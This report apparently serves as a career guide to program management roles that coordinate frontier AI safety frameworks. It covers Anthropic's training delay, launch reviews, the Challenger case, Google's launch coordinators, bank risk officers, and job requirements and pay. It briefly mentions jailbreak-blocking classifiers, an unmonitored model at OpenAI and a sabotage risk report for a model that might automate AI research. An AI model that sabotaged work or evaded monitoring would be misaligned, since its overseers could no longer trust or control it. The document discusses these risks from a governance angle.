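Anthropic has put off the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Scripps News describes a pause on new advanced models in general, while Business Today says it affects "some" of them. The narrower account fits better with Tech Trenches' list of releases, which includes new versions of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

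| | Next model | New frontier models already built |
|---|---|---|
| What is on hold | Pre-training | General release |
| Planned end | January, or later | No date |
| Condition | Amodei is satisfied with progress on safety and security | Better misuse classifiers |
| What it protects against | Theft of the weights, misalignment | Harmful use by customers |

A program manager would need separate entries for these measures because neither substitutes for the other. A secure cluster protects the weights during training, while a better classifier helps make the model safe to sell. The classifier condition is also easier to test, because staff can agree on acceptable rates of missed attacks and false alarms, then release the model once the classifier meets both. The condition of being "satisfied" with safety progress needs similarly specific criteria.

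Anthropic also has little experience of publicly holding a run to such a standard. Doing so could set the company back considerably. In the Associated Press report carried by WPXI, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. People will therefore feel pressure to be satisfied by January. Writing down clear criteria before then would make that pressure easier to resist.

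### Can outsiders check the delay?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. A company could in principle present a delay as a safety measure when the run was going to start late anyway, for example because its computing clusters weren't ready.

In its S-1, filed on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, Anthropic stated that it had "recently" decided to delay pre-training of a new frontier base model for more than a month to strengthen protection against the theft of weights and intellectual property. Investors can sue a company that lies in such a filing, so the statement is good evidence that Anthropic did delay something. Anthropic also filed before the November date had passed, so it probably didn't invent the delay to explain a missed start.

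The filing and the essay probably describe the same delay, since the lengths are compatible and both concern a new base model that Anthropic had not begun to pre-train. Tech Trenches treats this inference as settled. The filing gives theft as the reason, while the essay adds alignment, so Anthropic may have widened the delay's purpose in the meantime. Some reports on the filing, including the first sentence of NDTV's, described a pause in training, but the filing's risk factor concerned a run that had not started.

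Neither document gives an exact date. A delay from November to January could last up to 13 weeks, and "at least six weeks" sets only the lower limit. Without a starting date, an outsider could not tell whether a run that begins on 20 January is on time or has slipped again.

Anthropic described the decision to investors as a risk that could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, and to the public as a voluntary step towards a higher standard of safety. Both descriptions can be true, and a safety measure that cost nothing would be less convincing. WPXI reports that the share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking a major index had to buy the shares that day, so the rise does not help to settle the matter.

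Zvi had concluded from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would otherwise slow down only together with the rest of the industry. The six-week delay is a modest exception. Amodei's larger proposals, such as a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors, still depend on legislation.

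Anthropic could have produced better evidence with little effort. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches, so they may have been there when the company made the decision. Anthropic could have shown them the original training plan and let them confirm the date. For the rest of the delay, Anthropic could give an evaluator its criteria now and have that evaluator report in January which ones the company has met. The same evaluator could check the 14-day wait before new models help to train others, including which work Anthropic counts as exempt safety research.

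### What better coordination could have prevented

Most of these cases have more than one cause. The table lists the one that seems to have mattered most, and in several rows this is a judgment based on incomplete evidence.

| Case | Main cause | Could coordination have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | Missing record of approval | Probably, if access had depended on the record |
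| GPT-4o tests | Fixed launch date | Partly, with an earlier warning |
| Anthropic's late evaluation | Missing records | Yes |
| Shorter tests at OpenAI | Executive choice | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card | Unclear wording | Mostly |
| xAI's framework | Unknown | Only if the company had simply lost track |
| ASL-4 promise | Executive choice to change the policy | No, but a list would have made the change visible |
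| GPT-5.3-Codex | Unclear wording | Yes, if someone had asked in time |
| Unmonitored model at OpenAI | Wrong estimate of its abilities | Partly |
| Open test environments | Unchecked instruction | Yes |

Missing records are the most preventable cause and the easiest to fix. The unchecked instruction at Anthropic is an example, because the company had a rule but apparently no proof that anyone had followed it.

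Companies can prevent unclear wording too, though some of it is to be expected. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares the companies' early commitments to the first version of a product, released while still rough and then improved. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argues that waiting for polished rules could take decades, and that critics should ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. This argument is persuasive for rules about dangers that nobody can measure yet, but weaker for words like "release" or "and", which a company can define quickly. It also supports fixing the text as soon as someone finds a problem, but OpenAI was still using version 2 of its framework nine months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

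Coordination can reveal early that a review needs more time, but it can't provide that time when the launch date is fixed. The problem may get worse, because Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that AI's contribution to its own research could push progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). If new models arrive faster than the tests can run, a well-kept schedule will show the conflict earlier, but somebody will still have to delay the launch.

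The remaining cause is executives' decisions, which explain the shorter tests at OpenAI and nearly every hold in 2026. No published threshold forced Anthropic to withhold Mythos or OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A program manager can make sure the executives see the test results and the objections before deciding, and that there is a record if they go ahead anyway. But in the GPT-4o case, the executives already knew the team had only a week.

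## How much influence does the coordinating work bring?

A coordinator has influence if their work changes a launch, for example by leading the company to test for longer or release the model to fewer people. None of the three companies says its program managers have a vote on releases, so any influence they have comes earlier, while the decision-makers are still forming their views.

### Before the decision

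Setting the calendar affects how hard it is to change a plan later. *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter of Google's book on running large online services, discusses features timed to launch during a conference speech. It suggests preparing a spare set of slides announcing that the feature will arrive over the next few days, so that an executive can postpone the feature without cancelling the speech. A program manager for an AI launch could likewise ask the communications team to draft one announcement for a full release and another for a limited one. This takes an afternoon and makes the limited release easier to choose if a test goes badly.

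Choosing what reaches the agenda matters because time is limited. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that version 3.0 should ideally have set a somewhat lower bar for guaranteed outside reviews of Risk Reports, and that the bar was high partly because the drafters were short of time and spent their effort elsewhere. One more meeting on the subject might have given outsiders an earlier guaranteed look at Anthropic's reasoning. A coordinator who drafts the agenda can propose that meeting, though someone more senior can remove it.

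Deciding when a review counts as complete can matter even more. Karnofsky describes confusion inside Anthropic about what its "ASL-3" security standard required. Some staff thought the company had to prevent even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the model weights. Others thought the standard did not cover such insiders. Karnofsky considers the first goal unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. He thinks the company probably met the narrower standard even without its main new control, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Whether the review was finished therefore depended on how people read the standard.

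A program manager can't settle a question like that alone, but can refuse to start the clock until the head of security has written down an answer. OpenAI asks its governance program manager to give each piece of work "clear criteria for completion", and setting those criteria comes close to making this kind of choice.

Coordinators also write the summaries that executives read, record objections and conditions, and decide how early to pass on bad news. NASA's launch of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-documented case in which all of this went wrong.

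### The Challenger launch review

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) concluded that the people who approved the launch did not know about the recent problems with the seals or the engineers' continuing objections.

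NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. Contractors certified their own parts at Level IV, project managers reviewed them at Level III, and the shuttle program manager reviewed them at Level II. The head of space flight chaired the final review at Level I. Every formal step took place as planned, but the reports left out the most important problem.

Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, reviewed the readiness papers after the accident and found that an early one gave figures for O-ring erosion and expressed limited concern. A later one only referred back to those figures. From then on, the papers noted only that erosion had happened again and was not a concern. The booster project also did not classify erosion as an "anomaly", so nobody entered it in the log that would have brought it to Aldrich's attention. The readiness papers for Challenger's last flight, several inches thick, did not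 mention the O-ring problems. In its history of the joint, the Commission found that NASA had played the problems down in management briefings as they grew worse.

Conditions on launches also failed to reach senior managers. In July 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches because of problems with the booster seals. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last flight. Neither Aldrich nor the head of space flight knew about the constraint or the waivers. A coordinator with no authority over the launch could have listed the open waivers on the first page of the readiness papers.

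On the evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended not flying below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any previous flight. NASA officials challenged them. Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves for half an hour, and one of them asked the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". The managers reversed the recommendation, and NASA asked for the new one in writing.

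William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, learned the next morning that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed the launch. He testified that he did not pass this on because he had seen the company's signed fax approving it. He had only been told about the objection, which the company had since abandoned. If the engineers' own recommendation had been attached, he would have had to weigh two conflicting documents.

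There was also time to escalate. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager, suggested that evening that somebody alert Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, confirmed to the Commission that he decided not to. Reinartz and Mulloy did telephone Aldrich around midnight about the booster recovery ships and the ice on the launch pad, but they apparently never mentioned the seals. NASA's safety staff could not raise the matter either. The Commission noted in its chapter on safety that nobody had invited them to the teleconference with Thiokol and that they had no representative on the team that managed the countdown.

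The Commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the decision-makers had known all the facts. The launch director said after the accident that he would have waited for 53°F, but by then any other answer would have been very hard to give. The project managers believed the seals had ample margin, so a fuller report from them might only have passed on their confidence. NASA headquarters had also discussed the seals with Lucas's centre the previous summer, bypassing Aldrich, so some senior people already knew about the problem.

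The case is therefore strong evidence that people in the middle of an organization can keep executives from learning about a danger, but weaker evidence that telling the executives would have stopped the launch. Reinartz and Mulloy also directly managed the hardware projects, so they had far more authority than a program manager at an AI company has.

### An inside account from Anthropic

Karnofsky saw this kind of work up close. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of these policies and began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted one. In January 2025 he joined the company full time to work mainly on the policy, reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer. He could see which teams resisted the policy and which questions reached the officer. GovAI also says he led the work on version 3.0.

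He is defending his own rewrite, so he is not a neutral witness. According to a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, he also stands to gain financially from Anthropic through his marriage. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president, so few program managers could expect colleagues to give their views the same attention.

His main example of success is the protection against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Besides building a good classifier, staff had to handle wrongly blocked customers and requests for exemptions, and make sure that partners offering Anthropic's models on their own platforms ran the same classifiers. The staff involved had different managers and other priorities, and some disagreed about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with staff from many departments to keep the work coordinated.

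Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very much like its policy. Without one, some people would have prioritized protection and others would not have, and a gap in any one place would have weakened the whole. He is unsure whether the result was worth so much effort.

Several groups deserve credit for this result. Researchers developed the classifiers, which they prioritized largely because of the policy. Executives publicly adopted the goal and supported it. The people coordinating the work got the classifiers running wherever customers used the models. Their work was necessary, but it would have achieved nothing without the other two groups. Karnofsky's claim is also about the policy as a whole, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it.

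Karnofsky gives a smaller example, closer to a program manager's daily work. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, it wrote a report for the board and the public explaining why it believed they met the standard. Karnofsky worked on the report and found that gathering the information in one place showed the team where the protections were weakest. Since then, when someone has proposed weakening a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues have often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The report doesn't forbid such changes, but it makes them harder to make quietly, so whoever maintains a document like this has some influence over every later decision it covers.

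The coordinators' questions also affected what Anthropic promised. For each goal in the new Frontier Safety Roadmap, the drafters asked who would need to take part and whether those people thought it was achievable. Anthropic wanted goals ambitious enough to push its staff, as it believes the old policy did. A coordinator who knows that a team is overcommitted can keep the company from making a promise that the team can't fulfill, but could also talk the company out of a difficult promise that it should make.

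### What limits this influence

A program manager can report that a requirement is still open, but an executive can accept the gap and launch anyway. Karnofsky thinks the old policy got most of its force from a shared understanding that leaders supported its goals, so anything that endangered those goals met "friction and potential escalation". Escalation works only if an executive wants to hear about the problem. If that executive leaves or loses interest, the same warnings may get no response.

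The job also includes pressure to keep launches moving. Anthropic wants a policy manager who can "hold a line on process while staying pragmatic" when launch dates and safety obligations conflict. OpenAI wants its governance program manager to escalate disagreements and resource shortages, but also to speed up the work and avoid unnecessary process. These requests are sensible, since a process that wastes people's time soon loses support, but an impatient colleague can also use them to argue against almost any delay.

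Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" on risk assessments while the old policy still tied the higher thresholds to a possible pause. The pressure was to conclude that the models had not reached those thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. Still, if a senior adviser with his connections noticed the pressure, a program manager drafting the decision memo probably would too.

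Leaders can also rewrite the rules that a program manager relies on. One critic in the LessWrong discussion argued that a promise is not a commitment if the company can change it whenever it likes, and that Anthropic would really pause only if its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. The critic also recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding.

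Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy at any time, because he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through. This partly answers the objection, since a slow process gives employees and directors time to argue against a bad change, and somebody has to run that process. But Anthropic still dropped its commitment to pause, so the slow process delayed the change without preventing it. People can also use influence over a safety policy to loosen it, as happened here. Karnofsky thinks the looser policy will reduce risk more than the old one, and several of his critics think the opposite.

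Finally, much of the work may consist of chasing updates. Karnofsky worries that the safety-minded employees who do much of the work these policies create can neglect more important problems. People who have to carry out a requirement they find unreasonable may also follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and then mark it complete in the tracker without having reduced the risk.

Chasing updates can uncover problems, though. For example, two teams may give a program manager different answers about the same security standard. To catch this, the program manager needs enough time to read the answers and enough technical knowledge to notice that they conflict.

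### Google's launch coordinators

Google once gave its coordinators more formal power than these job advertisements offer. In 2004 it set up a small full-time team of launch coordination engineers. They audited new products for reliability, kept work moving across teams and signed off on launches they judged safe. They belonged to the department responsible for reliability, so they had more incentive to make sure a service worked than to launch it on time.

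Google's launch coordination engineers were gatekeepers, but Google also made them responsible for speeding launches up. When a product team cut corners to launch sooner, the engineers had to tell the people affected what might fail and how likely that was. They therefore sometimes let a risky launch through with a warning.

The launch coordinators' most useful tool may have been Google's definition of a launch as any new code that made a visible change for users. It left little room to argue that a release was too small or too experimental to review. Under that definition, opening Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in 2025 would have counted as a launch, whatever Google called it.

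The engineers worked from a checklist. If a service stored data, for example, the team had to set up backups. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from around 2005, also covered what would happen if a machine or a whole rack failed. To stop the list from growing, Google for a time required a vice president to approve each new question. It later asked for a reason for every question, ideally a past disaster.

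One Google engineer took 350 launches through the checklist in three and a half years, or about two a week. Google extrapolated from this record to estimate that the team, which had five members on average, handled over 1,500 launches in that period. The estimate doesn't measure how many launches the engineers improved, and Google doesn't report how often they refused to sign off or how many failures they prevented.

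Google acknowledges that engineers under pressure tended to bypass any process they found too burdensome. It gave low-risk launches a much shorter checklist, and by 2008 these made up 30% of reviews. Yet in 2009 the difficulty of launching a small new service was notorious inside the company. Kirsch (2017) reports in *Reliable Launches at Scale* that Google eventually turned the checklist into a self-service tool that the coordinators maintained. After that, their influence came more from choosing the questions than from attending each review.

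AI companies can copy the definition and the sign-off more easily than the checklist. Websites fail often and visibly, and engineers can usually repair them, so Google had many past failures to learn from. An AI company hopes never to see the disasters its framework describes, so it has to write many of its checklist questions without past examples.

A checklist can also make people ignore something it doesn't cover. On the morning of the Challenger launch, an inspection team measured about 8°F (−13°C) near the bottom of the right-hand booster, the one that later failed. The team did not report the reading because the launch rules set no temperature limit for that surface.

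### Risk officers at American banks

There is some statistical evidence from banking on whether the standing of risk staff matters. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 listed companies that own banks and together held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was in each year from 1994 to 2009.

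Four parts of the index cover whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two cover whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

The researchers compared this index with "tail risk", which they define as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the statistical model. For an average bank, that would reduce tail risk from 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008.

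By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, up from 40% in 1994. Banks still differed in the officer's rank and pay, and in the board's attention to risk.

Ellul and Yerramilli's results count against the possibility that banks appoint risk managers only to satisfy their supervisors and give them no real power, but they do not prove that strong risk officers made banks safer. A cautious bank may both avoid large risks and promote its risk officer. The banks that did worst in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in the following years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did, which suggests that a bank's culture influences both how much risk it takes and how strong its risk function is.

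The researchers tried to separate these explanations, partly by comparing each bank with itself over time. They conclude that changes in a bank's appetite for risk cannot explain the whole relationship, but acknowledge that the explanations are very hard to tell apart. Smaller holdings of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis could also have been an explanation, but the link between stronger risk functions and smaller holdings was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for a more complicated effect of bank size.

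The study covers senior risk officers, not the staff who coordinate their work. The roles closest to these officers at AI companies are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's head of preparedness. If the finding applies to AI companies, a program manager's influence probably depends more on the rank of the executive they work for than on their own title. No AI company has a daily measure of catastrophic risk comparable to a share price, so nobody can yet repeat the study there.

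### Signs of influence in a given post

A candidate can learn little about a post's influence from its title, but can ask about four things before accepting it. A board member could ask the same questions about an existing post.

| Sign | Little influence | Real influence |
|---|---|---|
| Access to decision meetings | Prepares the papers and hears the result | Attends, and can speak before the decision |
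| Line to the board | Drafts slides that executives then edit | Reports to directors at fixed times, with no executive able to change the report |
| Authority to mark a review incomplete | Can record a gap that others may ignore | The release waits until the gap is closed or a named executive accepts it in writing |
| Past launches changed by a review | General praise for the process | A specific launch with a later date, narrower access or an added safeguard |

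Anthropic's policy manager has a place in the launch readiness forums, which at least partly meets the first test. OpenAI's governance program manager may work on board oversight, but preparing documents for directors does not necessarily let the manager give them unwelcome news. Neither advertisement mentions a right to mark a review incomplete, though Anthropic does ask its policy manager to "confirm" that each model meets the required standard. A candidate could ask what happened the last time someone could not confirm this.

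Past launches are the most informative sign because they show what the company did when acting on a review meant giving something up. They can still mislead, because a review may change nothing when the model is ready, and a coordinator who raises a problem two months early may prevent a delay without anyone noticing. It therefore helps the candidate to ask about small changes too, such as an extra week for outside testers or a condition added to an approval. It also helps to ask who caused a change. If a researcher found the problem and an executive acted on it, the coordinator may have contributed by getting the finding to the executive in time.

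## Which backgrounds lead into this work?

The first frontier safety framework dates from September 2023, so nobody has long experience with them. Employers look for people who have done similar work elsewhere, such as launching software, preparing for audits, handling online abuse or making policy. Job advertisements show which backgrounds employers want, but employers rarely announce whom they hired, so the actual mix of backgrounds among their program managers could be quite different.

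### What employers ask for

In January 2026 Anthropic required no minimum years of experience for its policy program manager. It wanted a "flexible generalist" who had, or could quickly develop, a deep understanding of the catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In July it asked for at least eight years of experience running compliance or governance programs in which missing a step "had real external consequences", such as regulatory operations, trust and safety launch reviews, and security or privacy compliance. It considered knowledge of the policy itself only a plus.

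OpenAI sets no minimum for its governance post either, but it lists research program management, strategy and operations, technical risk management, and work with boards or advisory committees as helpful experience. It asks its safety program manager to have a graduate degree in computer science, engineering or management, or equivalent experience. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment* post, on the company's site in June 2026, may be the easiest way in. OpenAI asks for four years of experience in fields as varied as operations, partnerships and recruiting, and the work ranges from planning projects to scheduling meetings.

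Google DeepMind tends to ask for more years of experience. It wanted five years working on large product launches for its launch post in 2025, and eight years of program management for *Technical Program Manager, Safety, Alignment and Collaboration, DeepMind* (2026). *Governance Manager, Frontier AI Safety and Policy, DeepMind* (August 2026) requires seven years in public policy, national security or the AI industry, and three years focused on frontier AI safety and governance. No company had published a framework three years before that advertisement, so few people can meet the three-year requirement.

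These requirements may be less strict than they appear. Anthropic tells applicants that not every strong candidate meets every qualification, and all three companies often accept equivalent experience in place of a degree.

### Pay

Jobs with "technical" in the title usually pay more. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Security* starts at $290,000, and OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, AI Safety & Safeguards* goes up to $445,000. The table gives base salaries in the United States.

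| Post | Date | Advertised salary | Minimum experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy | January 2026 | $190,000–285,000 | None stated |
| Anthropic, policy | July 2026 | $190,000–235,000 | 8 years |
| Anthropic, safeguards (technical) | December 2025 | $290,000–365,000 | "Several years" |
| Anthropic, security (technical) | January 2026 | $290,000–365,000 | None stated |
| Anthropic, launches (technical) | May 2026 | $365,000–435,000 | "Several years" |
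| OpenAI, safety | May 2026 | $162,000–240,000 | None stated |
| OpenAI, alignment | June 2026 | $162,000–240,000 | 4 years |
| OpenAI, governance | September 2026 | $239,000–328,000 | None stated |
| OpenAI, safety and safeguards (technical) | November 2026 | $207,000–445,000 | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, safety launches (technical) | September 2025 | $183,000–271,000 | 5 years |
| Google DeepMind, senior post in AI safety (technical) | Early 2026 | $183,000–271,000 | 8 years |
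| Google DeepMind, governance manager | August 2026 | $188,000–205,000 | 7 years, and 3 in AI safety |

The lowest salary for Anthropic's launch manager is $130,000 above the highest in the July advertisement for its policy manager. Technical skill probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic asks the launch manager for enough technical knowledge to work closely with machine learning researchers, while the policy manager has to read an evaluation report and ask good questions about it. The security post supports this explanation because it also involves work on commitments under the policy, yet its lowest salary is still $55,000 above the policy manager's highest.

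The policy manager who has to report that a model is not ready probably earns much less than the person trying to launch it. Ellul and Yerramilli counted pay as one sign of a bank risk officer's standing. If pay also reflects standing among more junior staff, the policy manager starts conversations about a model's readiness at a disadvantage.

The comparison is only rough. OpenAI's range for its safeguards post is very wide because one advertisement covers several openings at different levels. Google DeepMind gives the same range for two posts, although it asks for five years of experience for one and eight for the other, which also includes managing a team. It also adds bonuses, and the governance manager's 15% target would bring the total for that post to between $216,000 and $236,000.

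None of the advertisements includes a value for equity. In 2024 Anthropic told applicants that equity would be "a major component" of their total compensation, so a difference in equity could outweigh a difference in salary. A candidate comparing two offers needs to know how many shares each includes, the vesting schedule, and the rules on selling the shares.

### Technical program management

The most direct route to the launch and safeguards posts is experience launching software at a large company. People with that experience already know how to find the tasks that determine a release date, get teams to admit they are behind schedule, and run a meeting in which engineers disagree. Google DeepMind calls a technical degree an advantage for its launch post but does not require one.

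Anthropic seems willing to teach such people the subject. For its security post, it wants experience with programs that need engineering-level knowledge, including the ability to query a database, but it accepts "a willingness to learn" about cybersecurity or regulatory compliance.

A newcomer from technical program management still has to learn what a capability assessment can and cannot establish, and which parts of a framework are legally binding. Adjusting to a different idea of success may be harder, because most technical program managers build a reputation by delivering on time, while good work in this job sometimes means assembling the evidence that leads executives to postpone a launch. Interviewers could test whether candidates can make this adjustment by asking about a launch they helped delay.

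### Compliance and audit

Compliance staff are used to turning a vague rule into a specific task, deciding beforehand what would prove the task is complete, and keeping that proof. They have also had to show it to people looking for mistakes. Anthropic's July advertisement for a policy manager fits this background best.

Anthropic also hires people with compliance backgrounds for related jobs. Its *Security Controls Assurance Lead* joins a team that turns legal, customer and voluntary obligations into controls for other teams to carry out. Anthropic advertised that post at $345,000 in July, so a compliance background does not have to mean lower pay. It was also looking for a compliance governance lead to test controls, manage policies from first draft to staff training, and run the software that holds the compliance team's central record. Someone who had done this work at a bank would find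 most of a commitments tracker familiar.

People trained in compliance would find the evidence in this work unfamiliar. A privacy auditor can get a yes-or-no answer on whether a former employee still has access to a database, but no such check can settle whether a model is close to a capability threshold. Someone from compliance may be tempted to treat a complete file as proof that a model is safe. They would need to spend time with evaluators, learning how a test can produce a reassuring score for the wrong reason.

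### Trust and safety

Trust-and-safety staff know how people misuse a popular product and what happens when protections misfire, and they think in terms of error rates. For example, if a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of 50 million harmless requests a day, it interrupts 50,000 of them, and someone has to decide whether catching a few more attackers justifies those interruptions. Anthropic asks its safeguards program manager to understand this trade-off and accepts experience in either AI safety or trust and safety.

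OpenAI wants its safety program manager to know content moderation. For its technical safeguards post, it mentions violent misuse, child safety and cybersecurity as relevant experience. In *Senior Staff Technical Program Manager for Safety and Privacy, GeminiApp, DeepMind* (2026), Google DeepMind prefers candidates with a record in trust and safety, privacy, data governance or cybersecurity, on top of ten years in program management.

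A trust-and-safety background leaves two gaps. Content moderators learn from millions of past cases, but there are almost none for the severe harms that the frameworks cover. Trust-and-safety work also usually begins once a product has users, so a moderator may never have worked with the alignment researchers who study how a model behaves before launch.

### Policy and research

Policy staff can read a law or a framework closely, notice an undefined word and predict how a regulator will react. The job posting *Senior Standards and Governance Manager, DeepMind* asks for two years of experience explaining technical ideas to policymakers or policy limits to researchers. Google DeepMind's governance manager, who has a similar role, negotiates how governments test the company's models and turns new standards into launch and compliance practices. Someone from policy may lack experience getting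 dozens of small tasks finished by a deadline, and may be slower to see that engineers could not carry out a sensible rule.

Researchers can tell whether a test measured what it was supposed to measure, a skill most other candidates lack, and other researchers are more likely to trust them. Many would earn less after the move. OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) advertised $310,000–460,000, compared with $239,000–328,000 for the governance program manager. Researchers would also have to enjoy organising other people's research more than doing their own.

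In 2024 Anthropic wanted to borrow methods from nuclear security, biosecurity, aerospace and autonomous vehicles. That year it advertised for a risk manager who knew techniques such as STPA, a method for finding unsafe commands that people and machines could issue to each other, and CAST, which applies similar reasoning to past accidents. It also wanted someone to run "fire drills" on its procedures.

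Neither of the 2026 advertisements for a policy manager mentions these fields. The omission may be a loss, because safety engineers are used to planning for rare disasters, a skill that neither compliance nor content moderation teaches well.

### Consulting

There is little evidence that people enter this work through management consulting. None of the advertisements in the table lists consulting as relevant experience, and these sources do not show that any of the office-holders described below worked as a consultant.

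The nearest match is OpenAI's governance post, which emphasizes strategy, executive decisions and board-facing work. Another close match is Google DeepMind's *Senior Strategic Portfolio Manager, Frontier Safety, Alignment, and Collaboration, DeepMind* (2026), which involves yearly planning, budgets and projects for a vice president. It pays $252,000–275,000 plus a 20% target bonus, but requires eight years of program or project management experience.

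A consultant would probably be good at learning an unfamiliar subject in a few weeks, interviewing people who disagree, and writing a short recommendation for executives. But consultants often leave soon after making the recommendation, and most of the work in this job comes afterwards, such as checking six months later that a condition still holds. A former consultant would make a stronger case by describing a process they ran for years than by listing clients.

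### People who have led these functions

The careers of senior office-holders are a poor guide for someone applying to be a program manager, though they are easier to find. Companies choose these leaders to make or defend technical judgments, and several were founders or already senior when appointed.

AI Productivity reports that Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Both co-founded the company and are physicists by training. Kaplan is also a professor at Johns Hopkins University and Anthropic's chief science officer, according to the encyclopedia article *Jared Kaplan*. McCandlish led research at OpenAI before Anthropic, according to NeuronFeed's *Sam McCandlish*.

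Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, came from philanthropy. Mathews and Goldman (2025) report in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI* that he co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. His title at Anthropic, "member of technical staff", gave almost no indication of what he did, so searching by job title will miss some of the people who shape these policies. He had also once been a roommate of Anthropic's chief executive, so others cannot copy his path.

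OpenAI's head of preparedness leads the technical work under the Preparedness Framework. The first person in the role, Aleksander Madry, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reports that OpenAI reassigned him in mid-2024 and that two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, then oversaw the work. By the end of 2025, Weng had left the company, Quiñonero Candela was running recruiting, and no one held the post permanently.

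OpenAI advertised its *Head of Preparedness* role at $555,000. The company asked for deep technical expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field, and for experience designing or running rigorous evaluations. A program manager only has to understand such evaluations.

In February 2026 the job went to Dylan Scandinaro. He had worked at the software companies Palantir and Unity, the robotics company Everyday Robots, and then Google DeepMind, according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* (2026). At DeepMind he spent more than two and a half years as a product manager for synthetic data, which is artificially generated training material. He then worked on AI safety for nine months as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, according to The Decoder.

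Scandinaro's career includes more product management than the job advertisement implied, and he had worked at two of OpenAI's main competitors. His hiring suggests that experience inside a frontier AI company matters a lot. But this is one senior appointment, and a short list of employers doesn't show what he did at each of them.

### How a candidate can show fitness

A candidate without the right job title can still produce a sample of the work. A good exercise is to read a system card or a similar public document and write a one-page decision memo like those in a launch file.

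Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, would make a good subject. Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached the threshold for automating AI research. If it had, the policy required a written case explaining the risks of misalignment and the protections against them. Anthropic concluded that it had not, but admitted that reaching the threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than the previous one.

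The memo should state the finding and the doubt together, recommend the sabotage report as a condition of release, and describe a result that would reverse the decision. It should also list what the public documents leave open, such as whether the report was ready before customers got the model. The candidate could then ask someone who knows the subject to look for claims that sound more certain in the memo than in the source.

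Another exercise is to turn ten sentences of a framework into tracker entries and find the one that nobody could prove had been met. Anthropic's first policy had such a sentence, which called for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. In its 2024 review, the company found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence anyway. A candidate who asked which test would show that each promise had been kept could have spotted the problem just by reading the policy.

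Employers do not say they have hired anyone because of such a sample, but they clearly value short, careful writing. In its January application form, Anthropic asked candidates why they wanted to work there and noted that great answers are often 200–400 words. In 2024 the company also mentioned work trials as one factor in setting pay, so some applicants could expect to do part of the job before being hired.

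Knowing people in AI safety also helps. Google DeepMind prefers a governance manager with an "established, high-trust network" in the field, and OpenAI's alignment post calls for someone who knows the field or can quickly learn who is working on what. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed the Google DeepMind post in August. Hiring through these circles finds people who already care about severe risks, but it may miss experienced safety managers from hospitals or airlines who have never heard of the board.

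### Where people go afterwards

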